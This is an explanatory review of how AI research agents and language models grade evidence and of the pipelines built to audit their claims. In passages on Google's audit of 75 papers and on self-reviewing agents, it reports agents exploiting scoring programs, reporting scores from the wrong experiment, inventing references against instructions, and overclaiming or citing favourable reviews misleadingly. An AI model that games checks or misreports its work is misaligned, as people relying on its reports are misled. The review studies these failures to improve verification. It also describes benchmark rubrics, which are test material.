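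People also infer quality from reputation. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Cochrane review of a trial whose report did not mention allocation concealment (keeping recruiters from knowing which group the next patient will join). The reviewers still credited the trial with concealment because "an experienced investigator and clinical trial network" had run it. When Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compared Claude 2 with Cochrane authors, Claude 2 often assumed proper concealment where the authors had criticised its absence.

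Reading only part of a paper also lowers accuracy. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 245 trials in children, using the signalling questions from RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for rating randomised trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score was 0.60 when given one retrieved paragraph per question, 0.67 with five paragraphs and 0.71 with the whole paper.

To judge whether researchers reported only their most favourable results, a reviewer needs the protocol they wrote beforehand as well as the full paper. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, found that four models failed to retrieve public protocols, even after correctly identifying the trials' registration numbers.

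### The right level in the wrong words

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested how well agents report certainty. Its 65 questions come from 50 Cochrane reviews published between 2 July and 13 October 2026, after the stated training cut-offs of the major commercial models. Each question asks how a treatment affects one outcome, how certain the evidence is and what the harms are.

Gumus ran four agents on a laptop, using models that anyone can download: Muse Glimmer, Nemotron 3.5 Super, Qwen 3.8 and Ornith 1.5. The agents searched two medical databases, PubMed and Europe PMC, and read abstracts. In the main test, they could find the Cochrane review itself. Each agent answered each question three times, for a total of 780 runs.

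A program checked the citations against the agent's log, and an LLM judge decided the other criteria one at a time:

| Points | What earns or loses them |
|---|---|
| +3 | The direction of the effect |
| +2 | The estimate with its confidence interval |
| +2 | A GRADE certainty level within one step of the review's |
| +1 | Wording that matches the review's exact level |
| +1 | A reason for lowering the certainty, if the review's abstract gives one |
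| +2 | At least two relevant sources that the agent retrieved |
| +1 | The review's finding on harms or, failing that, on a second outcome |
| −6 | A citation that the agent never retrieved |
| −4 | An irrelevant source cited as support |
| −3 | Overclaiming: a certainty level more than one step too high, or an effect presented as proven |
| −3 | Treatment advice for a particular patient, or advice outside the question |
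| −2 | Refusal to answer |

The score is the points earned minus the penalties, with a minimum of zero, divided by the points available:

score = max(0, points earned − penalties) / points available

One review found that counselling plus nicotine replacement raised quit rates among psychiatric inpatients, with low certainty. That question has 11 points available. An otherwise perfect answer that says the treatment "increases" quitting, instead of "may increase" it, scores 10/11, or 0.91. An answer that calls the evidence "high certainty" loses three points for level and wording and three more as a penalty, leaving 5/11, or 0.45. A perfect answer with one mistyped article number also scores 0.45. (In all, ten answers cited an article that the agent had not retrieved, and eight of those were typing slips. Gumus questions whether a slip should cost as much as an invention.)

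The agents' average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, too close together to rank them. They lost some criteria much more often than others:

| Criterion | Share of runs that lost it, from the best agent to the worst |
|---|---|
| Certainty within one level | 2–4% |
| Direction of the effect | 3–7% |
| Estimate with its interval | 13–17% |
| Harms | 11–21% |
| Wording that matches the certainty | 19–33% |

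The certainty result is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that wrote "moderate" every time would be within one level on 55 of the 65 questions (85%), which are those with high, moderate or low certainty. The agents did better than that, but the criterion does not show how often they named the exact level.

The wording result matters more. Of the 202 submitted answers that lost the wording point, 157 (78%) were worded too strongly and 30 too weakly. Most of the rest hedged in words outside GRADE's scale. In 92% of the runs that lost the point, the agent did name an acceptable certainty level, but only after the answer's opening sentence.

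Even after reading the Cochrane review, agents worded the finding too strongly in 114 of 639 answers (18%).

The prompt is probably responsible for some of the wording errors. It told agents to give a "bottom line" by choosing from four options: higher, lower, little or no difference, or insufficient evidence to tell. The first three suit high certainty and the last suits very low certainty, but none includes the "probably" or "may" needed for moderate and low certainty. Consistent with this, agents lost the wording point in 10% of runs on high-certainty questions, 29% on moderate, 48% on low and 5% on very low. It would be easy to test adding GRADE's standard phrases to the prompt, and I expect this would remove many of the errors.

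Gumus wrote the rubrics, and no physician had graded any of the answers when the paper appeared. The results come from four fairly small open models, so they do not show how the leading commercial agents word their findings.

### When the agent cannot copy the rating

The main test mostly measures whether an agent can find an existing rating and repeat it. The agents retrieved the Cochrane review in 83% to 87% of runs, but on average only 4% to 6% of its references. Gumus counts a score below 0.6 as a failure. When the agent had read the review, 2.3% of answers failed, compared with 29.8% when the agent had never retrieved it.

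Copying a careful rating is sensible if the rating is current. In one run, the agent running on Qwen 3.8 read a 2020 Cochrane review whose record listed newer reviews of the same question. The agent did not look for them and reported low certainty. The current review reports high certainty that the treatment makes no difference.

For 40 of the questions, Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews and anything published after the original reviewers' search date. Each agent answered each question once. Average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because 43 of the 160 runs reached the message limit without an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then classified the main fault in 28 of the submitted answers:

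| Main fault | Failed answers | Passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty understated | 10 | 1 |
| Overclaiming | 2 | 7 |
| Another fault, or none | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 11 |

Most of the failed answers understated the certainty. In all of those cases, the agent accurately described the evidence it was allowed to see, which excluded the pooled analysis behind the official rating. A cautious label is reasonable without that analysis, so these failures are weak evidence against the agents.

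The passing answers are more worrying, because seven of the eleven overclaimed. In one answer that scored 0.75, the agent on Muse Glimmer called the evidence high certainty and asserted little or no difference, but the review found the effect very uncertain. The same answer later rated the certainty "low to very low", and the judge accepted that. Across the sample, overclaiming (9) was nearly as common as understatement (11). These counts are rough, because the sample was chosen to include many low scores and a second Claude model agreed on the main fault in only 12 of 20 transcripts.

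Some strongly worded answers may also have lost their point unfairly. Across both tests, 202 of the 284 answers that lost a point for wording were too strong, and 92 of those stated without qualification that a treatment makes little or no difference. Gumus leaves physicians to decide whether these count as overstatement. Under GRADE's standard wording they seem to, since the low-certainty form is that a treatment "may" make little or no difference. If physicians excused all 92, 110 of the remaining 192 answers (57%) would still be too strong.

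### Models as raters of single trials

Rating a single trial is a narrower task than rating a body of evidence, and researchers have tested it more often. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave the model only the methods section of each trial and used RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, gave OpenAI's o3 full papers and web access. They compared its ratings with those of the original review authors and those of a panel of three reviewers who had not seen the original ratings.

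| Study | Model and test date | Trials and tool | Overall agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2, 2024 | 100, RoB 2 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 40, RoB 2 | 65–70% | Not given |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | 75, RoB 1 | 51% | 0.22 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3, 2025 | 100, RoB 2 | Not given | 0.06–0.13 |
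| Gandhi and colleagues | o3, 2025 | 50, RoB 2 | 46% with the panel, 36% with the review authors | 0.23 and 0.14 |

The prompts also differed. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each domain from the official guidance and never named the tool, to discourage the model from recalling published ratings. Rose and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a professional reviewer and gave it rules for combining seven domains. Because of a gap in those rules, a model that followed them literally would rate a trial "high risk" if it found insufficient information in one domain and low risk in all the others. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to rely strictly on what the paper reported. Because the studies used different prompts, tools and versions of kappa, small differences between the rows mean little.

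Agreement with the panel varied by domain. For o3, kappa was 0.43 on randomisation but 0.03 on deviations from the intended treatment. GPT-4o reached 0.54 on randomisation. Claude 2 did best on missing data (0.31) and worst on selective reporting (0.10). A paper often describes its randomisation in a sentence or two, whereas judging deviations requires working out what patients and doctors did and whether it affected the result.

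None of these figures describes a current model, because medical journals publish such tests slowly. For example, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) appeared in September 2026 but reports a study finished in February 2025. The results are more useful for showing how models go wrong than for estimating how often they do so now.

The human benchmark is also poor. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, notes that experienced reviewers using RoB 2 reached a kappa of only 0.16 overall, and 0.04 to 0.45 by domain. Claude 2's 0.22 compares well with these figures, but matching people's usual level of agreement does not show that a model is reliable. When people disagree this much, a model's low score may also reflect errors in the reference ratings.

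Human raters can agree more closely if they prepare. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which four raters first decided together how to apply RoB 2 to their topic, and then reached an agreement of 0.42. The reviewers on Gandhi and colleagues' panel reached an agreement of 0.56 with one another, well above o3's agreement of 0.23 with the panel.

### What a model's "high risk" is worth

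Claude 2 was too lenient in judging risk of bias. In 18 cases, Claude and the Cochrane authors gave a domain opposite ratings, one "low risk" and the other "high risk", and Claude gave the "low risk" rating in 16 of them. After rereading the trials, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues agreed with the Cochrane authors in six cases, agreed with Claude in none, and chose "some concerns" in the other twelve. GPT-4o made similar mistakes, rating as low risk 12 of the 53 trials that people considered high risk.

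The reasoning model o3 tended to rate trials too harshly. It rated 17 of Gandhi and colleagues' 50 trials high risk, while the panel rated 11 high risk and the review authors 6. The panel agreed with only 5 of o3's 17 high-risk ratings. o3's "low risk" label was only slightly more informative. Of the 12 trials it rated low risk, the panel rated 7 low risk and 2 high risk.

Nyrhi and colleagues found that between 31% and 50% of the models' "high risk" labels matched the published rating. Gemini identified 5% of the high-risk trials, and o3 identified 55%. An auditor cannot apply one correction for leniency or harshness to all language models, because these tendencies vary with the model and probably with the prompt.

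A rater can also have high accuracy but little skill. Huang, Lai and colleagues call the accuracy of their model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "commendable". For half of their 40 trials, the question was the effect of taking the treatment as instructed, and the human reviewers rated all 20 high risk. The model was right 70% of the time, but always answering "high risk" would have scored 100%. Reviewers rated 15 of the other 20 trials "some concerns", so always choosing that label would have scored 75%, while the model scored 65%. The model was much faster, at 1.9 minutes per trial instead of 31.5, but always giving the same label would also be fast.

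### Right answers and the wrong label

The same model did better on RoB 2's narrow signalling questions, with an average accuracy of 83%, but it often chose the wrong label even when its answers led to the right one. Huang, Lai and colleagues tested this by applying the official RoB 2 algorithm to its answers instead of using its labels. For the trials about taking the treatment as instructed, accuracy rose from 55% to 95% on deviations from treatment and from 70% to 90% overall.

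Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, measured this problem in ten models with the LogiMed-RoB benchmark. Its RoB 2 part has 626 assessments from 201 trials, with 22 signalling questions each. The model answers the questions, then judges each domain and the trial as a whole. Software works out which judgements follow from the model's own answers. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, since a model could answer every question wrongly and still make the judgements that follow from its answers.

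| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers follow-up questions only when they apply | 98.9% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Domain judgement follows from the answers | 87.6% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Overall judgement follows from the domains | 99.6% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Every step of an assessment is consistent | 45.1% | 29.9% | 23.8% |

Huang, Tang and colleagues attribute the low figures in the last row to a "catastrophic" compounding of errors over many steps, but there seems to be a simpler explanation. Gemini's judgements in the five domains were consistent 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time. If errors in the domains were independent, all five judgements would be consistent in about 47% of assessments, which is almost exactly what the benchmark found. The lowest rate, 58%, was for deviations from the intended treatment. If Gemini had been perfect in that domain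 and no better in the others, the figure would have been about 81%.

An agent can avoid most unwarranted labels by answering only the narrow questions and letting software derive the label. Under RoB 2, a reviewer may overrule the algorithm's proposed result, but recording the reason each time would give an auditor something to check.

The benchmark's other part tests whether a correct label is based on the right evidence. For 1,048 judgements made with RoB 1, models had to choose a label and quote the text that supported it. Huang, Tang and colleagues classify a correct label as a "blind guess" if the quotation's overlap with the one a human expert chose is below 0.8. They calculate overlap by dividing the number of distinct words the two quotations share by the number of distinct words across both. They report blind-guess rates from 32% to 48%.

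That standard is very strict. Suppose the expert quoted 20 different words and the model quoted those 20 plus six more. The overlap is 20/26, or 0.77, so the model's correct answer counts as a blind guess. With a threshold of 0.1, Gemini 3 Flash's blind-guess rate falls from about 46% to 3%. The headline figure seems to mainly measure how exactly a model reproduced the expert's excerpt.

Even when a model's quotation closely matched the expert's, the model chose the wrong label in 19% to 40% of cases. So an auditor who finds the right passage beside a label still has to judge whether the passage supports the label.

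### Reporting checklists

A reporting checklist is used to check whether a paper states certain things, such as where its data came from, not whether the researchers did the study well. A paper can score high by fully reporting a bad method, so an agent that labels a study "high quality" because of a high score makes much the same mistake as one that copies a paper's description of itself.

Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, had GPT-4o apply the 26-item CHEERS checklist to 110 health economic studies. Two people scored each of its 2,860 answers for accuracy and supporting evidence. The paper reports 72.3% agreement by the harsher reviewer's score and 94.7% by the more lenient one.

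The 72.3% counts only accurate answers with adequate support, while the 94.7% counts every accurate answer. If every accurate answer counts, the harsher reviewer's ratings give 77.6% (2,219 of 2,860). The 72.3% and 94.7% may both be too high, because the reviewers were scoring the model's verdict and may have leaned towards it. It would have been a better test if the reviewers had completed the checklist before seeing the model's answers.

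### Agents that review their own research

AI research has no library of expert ratings like Cochrane's, so a comparison with experts usually requires recruiting them. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recruited the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each paper, six days and $3,000 of model use. The agent had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, and the original authors graded the result.

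The authors gave one paper 2 ("Reject") and the other 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had also obtained reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. The subagent was more lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject", but it never recommended acceptance.

The agents' reviews identified many of the faults that the experts found. One paper tested a few signals for detecting a change in a model's input data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The expert called this "a huge leap". The agent's own review objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". But the reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, even though the experiments needed redesigning.

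Kirgis and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change their approach. That is possible, but the agents kept the same approach after repeated rejections, so a harsher label might not have helped.

The agents also gave too much weight to a favourable opinion. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, although the other reviewers were much more critical. Both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. The recommendation was real, but a reader who saw only that would have been misled.

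Two papers are a small sample, and the experts knew an AI had written them. Since both papers were bad, the study also cannot show whether the agents' reviews distinguish good research from bad or reject everything. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and its reviews also rejected the drafts.

### Confidence scores with too little behind them

Some research agents store each claim with a confidence score and a list of evidence. Software can search these records for suspicious labels without any expert ratings. Takagi (2026), in *Your AI Scientist Is Lying to Itself*, describes a detector with seven checks and applies it to two systems. One had recorded 35 claims and 178 items of evidence, and the other had run 21 machine learning experiments. The detector reported 47 anomalies, 10 of them high severity. Four of the checks bear directly on confidence labels:

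| Check | What it looks for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported confidence | A high score with little evidence, such as above 0.75 with fewer than five items | 8 of the 10 claims in one project |
| Unresolved contradictions | Substantial evidence against a claim whose status has not changed | 12 claims, with 40–67% of their evidence against them |
| Circular evidence | Claim A depends on claim B, which depends on claim A | 12 cases, all low severity |
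| Uniform confidence | Nearly the same score on every claim | None |

The last two checks have sensible aims, but the only circular cases in this test were pairs of claims that referred to each other. The uniform-confidence check never flagged anything, so the test gives no evidence that it works.

The most striking case was a claim with a confidence of 0.98 and one item of evidence. It deserves a closer look, but the score could still be right, since one well-run experiment can justify high confidence. Takagi set the thresholds by hand and did not report whether the flagged claims were true. An agent could also pass the check by splitting one source into five items.

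The contradiction check is better justified. One claim kept a confidence of 0.60 even though two of its three pieces of evidence were against it. If the claim started at even odds and the pieces of evidence are independent and equally strong, its probability should be below 0.5. The agent would need to explain why the one supporting piece outweighed the other two.

Another of Takagi's results could easily be due to chance. In the machine learning experiments, accuracy changed direction at 14 of 17 opportunities, which Takagi takes as a sign that the agent had no coherent strategy. A series of independent random numbers changes direction about two thirds of the time, or roughly 11 times in 17, and 14 is not far from that with so few experiments.

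### Stated confidence against accuracy

Only 1.2% of studies of language models in health care assessed calibration or uncertainty, according to a systematic review that Gumus cites. Yuan and colleagues measured their agent's calibration only on search questions, so the result may not hold for the claims in a long report. Kirgis and colleagues say, based on their own earlier tests, that current frontier models complete more tasks than before but are still poor at identifying which ones they have completed successfully.

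An easier alternative is to ask a model the same question several times and trust the answers that stay the same. The studies of single trials suggest that this works badly for quality labels. Claude 2 gave the same judgements all three times for 68 of 100 trials, but its agreement with Cochrane's judgements was about the same for those trials as for the other 32. GPT-4o matched its own earlier overall rating for 75% of trials and the human rating for 51%. For the four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested with RoB 2, kappa was 0.34 to 0.52 against the models' own earlier ratings and at most 0.13 against the published ratings.

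## Verification pipelines and what they catch

Each check described so far tests for one kind of fault. Auditing a whole report requires deciding which checks to run, in what order, and what to do with a claim that fails.

### The order of the checks

Some checks depend on others. A program can't compare a claim with Smith 2021 until it has found Smith 2021, and there is little point in doing so if the journal has retracted the paper. It also makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, so that fewer claims need the more demanding ones. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) applies this idea within a single check. It first compares a claim with the cited paper's abstract. If necessary, it moves on to passages from the paper, which it then treats as the main evidence.

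Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, describes a complete pipeline for manuscripts, which runs on the author's own computer:

1. Look for contradictions between the manuscript's text, tables and figures.
2. Look up each reference, compare its details with the official record, and check a list of about 60,000 retractions.
3. Download the cited papers that are freely available.
4. Look for contradictions within each cited paper.
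5. Find the passages that bear on each claim and ask a language model whether they support it. At the same time, check that the works in the cited papers' own bibliographies exist.
6. Combine the results into a reliability score for each reference.

For a paper with 50 references, 30 of them available in full, the pipeline takes about 800 model calls and up to 30 minutes on the first run. It does not check the other 20 references against their full text. In a test on 30 papers, it caught 98.5% of the errors Samsonau had planted, though real errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

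The reliability score mostly measures how well documented a source is. A reference starts at 0.9 if an index confirms it and the full text is available, 0.7 if only the record is available, and 0.3 if no index lists it. Each wrong detail lowers the score by 0.1, and a retracted paper scores 0. News stories and guides lose 0.2, so an accurate software manual that no index lists could score 0.1. Smith's comparison of self-selected teams would start at 0.9, because the score doesn't depend on how the teams were selected.

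### What to do with a claim that fails

The simplest response to a failed check is to delete the claim. This is right when the claim has no evidence behind it, but it also removes true claims that the checker failed to match to a source. Softer wording suits a claim that goes further than its source. If Smith studied one company, "code review cuts defects by half" can become "one company's defects fell by about half after it adopted code review". Softer wording does not help a claim with no source, because adding "may" to an invented claim does not make it low-certainty evidence.

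A new search can help when a claim is plausible but its citation is wrong. The agent should search for an answer to the question, because searching for support for the claim will probably return another page that only matches the topic. Human review costs the most, so it is best kept for claims that could change the decision.

A pipeline needs to record why a claim failed, because the right response depends on the reason. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) returns "insufficient" both when a source is weak and when its page no longer loads. The agent should weaken the claim in the first case and look for another copy of the page in the second. The same paper reports that deep research agents are unreliable at revising reports over several turns, so a pipeline should recheck the whole report after a correction, not just the sentence that failed.

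### Recording during writing, or auditing afterwards

An agent can record the evidence for each claim as it makes the claim, or an auditor can reconstruct the links between claims and evidence from the finished report. The main advantage of reconstruction is that it doesn't require the cooperation of the agent's makers. For example, the number checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built works on the files agents already produce.

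Rasheed and colleagues argue for checking an agent's work while it is under way, because a later audit cannot recover reasoning that nobody recorded and comes too late to stop errors from building up. If an agent misreads a benchmark in its first hour, it may spend the rest of the day testing the wrong library.

An agent that keeps a record of its own work can get it wrong. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, instead observes the agent's work and records it automatically. It marks each file as current, stale or unverified, and flags any citation that the agent wrote before the file's latest version. If the agent fixes a bug and redraws a chart, the reader is warned that the text may still describe the old chart.

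Even a perfect record of which page an agent opened does not show that the page supports the claim, so both designs still need the support check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built checks that can run at either time. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes three "probes", each a language model with a strict rubric:

- **Faithfulness:** does the source support the claim?
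- **Completeness:** does the text reflect the source's full message?
- **Sufficiency:** is the source strong enough for the claim?

The sufficiency probe comes closest of the three to checking an evidence grade, but it assesses one citation at a time, whereas the certainty of a claim depends on all the relevant evidence. NIST reports no accuracy figures for any of the probes.

### Google's Chain-of-Evidence

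The most developed example of recording during writing comes from Google. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, May 2026) presents a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, a research agent designed to meet it, and an audit that applies to any agent. Google's July article, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), calls the agent Science One.

The standard has two halves. Every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence (completeness), and every chain must genuinely support its claim (correctness). The evidence required depends on the type of claim:

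| Type of claim | Where its chain must lead |
|---|---|
| Citation | A work that exists and matches the description of it |
| Number | A recorded output, such as a line in an experiment log |
| Method | The code that implements it |
| Conclusion | Other claims that lead to it by reasoning a reader can verify |

Science One builds its bibliography from Semantic Scholar records and reads up to 100 papers in full per topic. After running its experiments, it writes an outline and tags every factual claim with a pointer to its evidence. Ordinary code then checks that the evidence exists and that the main score matches the best recorded result. A language model checks for contradictions, unfair comparisons and overclaiming, and another call rewrites the outline to fix any problems found. This cycle of checking and rewriting can run twice. If too few claims have support after that, the system abandons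 the paper.

The system then writes the full text from the outline, and the Claim Verifier checks each claim again. It compares numbers with the log and methods with the log's wording. For citations, a language model decides whether the abstract of the cited work supports the claim. According to Meng and Pfister, overstated claims are "restated conservatively rather than removed", but the May paper describes removing claims that the system cannot support. The system strips the tags from the final version, so a reader needs the working files to follow any chain.

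The tags make it possible to test the numbers directly. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) matched the log line they pointed to. Meng and colleagues examined the 12 failures and found that at most four were real errors.

However, the reported score only has to be within 5% of the logged one. If the log records an accuracy of 90%, a paper that reports 94% passes, even though a four-point gain could be its main result. When Meng and colleagues audited other systems, they found 13 papers whose main score differed from a fresh run on the same metric and scale. The gap was within 5% in nine of them, so a check with this tolerance could have missed those nine.

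### The audit of 75 papers

The audit ignores the tags and uses only a paper, its code and its bibliography. It has four checks:

- **Score verification** runs the submitted code again and compares the result with the paper's main score. The tolerance is 1%, or more if the score varies between runs.
- **Specification violation** asks five LLM judges whether the code breaks the task's rules, for example by exploiting the scoring program. A majority decides.
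- **Reference verification** looks up each bibliography entry in four scholarly databases.
- **Method-code alignment** asks LLM judges whether the code does what the paper describes.

Meng and colleagues ran Science One and four open-source systems three times on each of five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of copying data between clouds. All five systems used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

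| System | Score reproduced | Broke the rules | References not found | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (1.5%) | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (20.9%) | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9.5%) | 12 of 15 |
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

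(The score column leaves out one problem whose score depends on the speed of the hardware.)

One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the agent had presented an internal total as the benchmark score. In four AI Scientist papers, the agent reported a score from a different experiment than the one whose code it submitted. DeepScientist wrote every reference from memory, even though it had search tools and instructions to use them for references.

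The references column supports building a bibliography from database records. AI Scientist v2 also does this and had no phantom references. AutoResearchClaw's three phantom references were all copies of one entry, which gave a real paper the wrong title. The size of Science One's sample is unclear, because the paper elsewhere reports an average of 55 bibliography entries per Science One paper, which would total about 830, not 337.

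### How far to trust the audit

The team that designed Science One also wrote the standard, designed the audit and adapted the rival systems to the test. The comparison is therefore less independent than it looks in the table. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the team openly reports many of the problems.

The adaptation affected AI Scientist v2 most. Meng and colleagues changed how it selected its final code but did not regenerate its papers, so in all 15 runs the paper described a different algorithm from the one in the code. The researchers also put a call to the scoring program in the system's starting code, and the agent copied this call in all ten runs that broke the rules. They advise leaving this system out of comparisons on rule-breaking and on method-code alignment. AutoResearchClaw lost some of its scores because its programs relied on helper files that were missing when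 the auditors reran the code.

Science One's clean record on rule-breaking is also partly due to luck. One of its programs rearranged the columns of a table to inflate its score without solving the task properly. Only one of the five judges noticed, so the audit counted the paper as clean. The audit did record a violation for AI-Researcher, which used the same trick. People reviewed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but nobody searched systematically for failures that the checks had missed.

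The single misaligned Science One paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The July article cites this phrase as an example of what the rival systems did. The May paper attributes the phrase to Science One in the main text but to AI-Researcher in an appendix.

On each of the four checks, at least one rival did about as well as Science One, but only Science One did well on all four. Small differences, such as reproducing 12 scores instead of 11 or matching the code in 14 papers instead of 12, could easily be chance. Meng and colleagues conclude that recording evidence during writing produces more verifiable papers than reconstructing it later, but the systems differ in many other ways. A better test would run Science One with and without the tags.

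None of the four checks rates the strength of outside evidence. Reference verification confirms only that a cited work exists, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a real work may not support the claim. An agent could cite Smith's comparison of self-selected teams, call it "strong evidence", and pass all four checks. Overclaiming did affect Science One's papers. An automated reviewer gave its three papers on one problem scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues found that rejected papers tended to contain exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which the Claim Verifier does not fully catch.

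### Four measures of an auditable report

The Google audit looks for particular failures. Rasheed and colleagues instead propose measuring how easily someone could check a report. Their Auditable Autonomous Research standard, from February 2026, has four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete recorded path back to their sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
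- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between the sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

To judge soundness, a model gives each pairing of a claim and a source a support score from 0 to 1, and the pairing counts if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent writes a report with ten claims:

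| Claims | Path to a source | Citations | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 6–7 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 9–10 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 of 10 | 12 | 9 |

Coverage is 80% (8/10) and soundness is 75% (9/12). Seven of the ten claims have real support, but a reader couldn't learn this from either figure. If the agent removed two of the three bad citations from claim 8, soundness would rise to 90% (9/10), although the claim would be no better supported.

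The definition of coverage also needs work. The paper's example does not count a claim as covered if the claim's sources contradict it, which mixes coverage with soundness. By that rule, claim 8 would not count either, and coverage here would be 70%. The example also gives a soundness of 0.25. The paper explains this as one valid citation in four in a caption, but as one traceable claim in four in the text, although the example has only three claims.

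If the sources conflict on four points and the report mentions one of those conflicts, contradiction transparency is 25%. But this measure covers only sources the agent retrieved, so it cannot reveal contrary studies the agent never found.

Audit effort is the most useful of the four for planning. If an expert takes 5, 10, 15 and 30 minutes to verify four sampled claims, the average is 15 minutes, and ten claims would take two and a half hours. The figure depends on the expert. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that even PhD-level annotators were slower and made more errors on reports just outside their specialty, and that some claims could take hours. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, but a claim with one irrelevant source would then look easy to verify.

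Rasheed and colleagues have not applied these measures to real agents. They argue that constant checking causes only a short delay and saves much more time later by preventing unreliable reports. They also argue that graphs of claims and sources don't require too many resources, because software can check such a graph in milliseconds per claim. Following links in a finished graph may be that fast, but someone still has to judge whether each source supports its claim, which takes most of the half hour in Samsonau's pipeline.

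### Distrust that spreads through a graph

A graph of claims can also show which other claims are in doubt when one fails. *Plato's Cave*, a system that Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues presented at an AAAI symposium in 2026, uses a language model to turn a paper into a graph of up to 16 statements, with arrows showing which depend on which. Agents then search the web and score each statement from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including the strength of its evidence and the rigour of its methods. A statement's trust depends on its own scores and on the trust of the statements that support it.

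The system can combine the trust of the statements below a claim in several ways, including taking the minimum or the mean. As with weakest-link scoring of technical decisions, the minimum suits a claim that depends on every statement below it, but not one supported by several independent experiments. A single rule would work throughout a graph only if the graph marked which of these kinds of support each claim has.

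Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tested the system on 104 papers labelled good, neutral or bad. With its best settings, a randomly chosen good paper outscored a randomly chosen bad one about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They chose those settings using the same 104 papers, so the system would probably do worse on new ones. They did not compare it with a simpler method, such as asking a model to rate each paper directly. The median paper took 65 minutes and cost about $0.15 in model fees. The test does not show whether the system's separate scores for evidence strength are accurate, which an auditor of evidence grades would need to know.

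*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to repair research while an agent is still doing it. The graph links each problem to a gap in earlier work, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. When the system finds a weak point, it redoes that step and everything that depends on it. In one run, the gap concerned overcomplicated classifiers but the hypothesis was about how a model distributes its attention. The experiment had run successfully, so a system that only checked for completed steps would have missed the mismatch. EviGraph replaced the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim. If a repair creates more weak points or breaks a chain that was valid before, the system returns to an earlier version.

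EviGraph writes a paper only when every claim kept in its graph has a valid chain. Even so, only 38% of the claims in its finished papers could be traced to evidence from the research, compared with 27% and 14% for two other systems. Ren and colleagues explain that the figure is lower because the model that extracted claims for this test also picked up vague and implicit ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also shows that a paper can contain many claims that were never in the graph. Of the numbers reported in EviGraph's papers, 88% matched the experiment records, compared with 96% for one rival system.

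### Claims that lapse when the code changes

A claim about software can become false when someone edits the code. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, September 2026) links each claim to the code it describes. When an agent reports that the tests for a payment module pass, Assay stores a hash of that module and of everything it depends on. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. If someone edits the currency converter that the payment module uses, the hash changes and the claim lapses until the agent runs the tests again, but an edit to an unrelated module has no effect.

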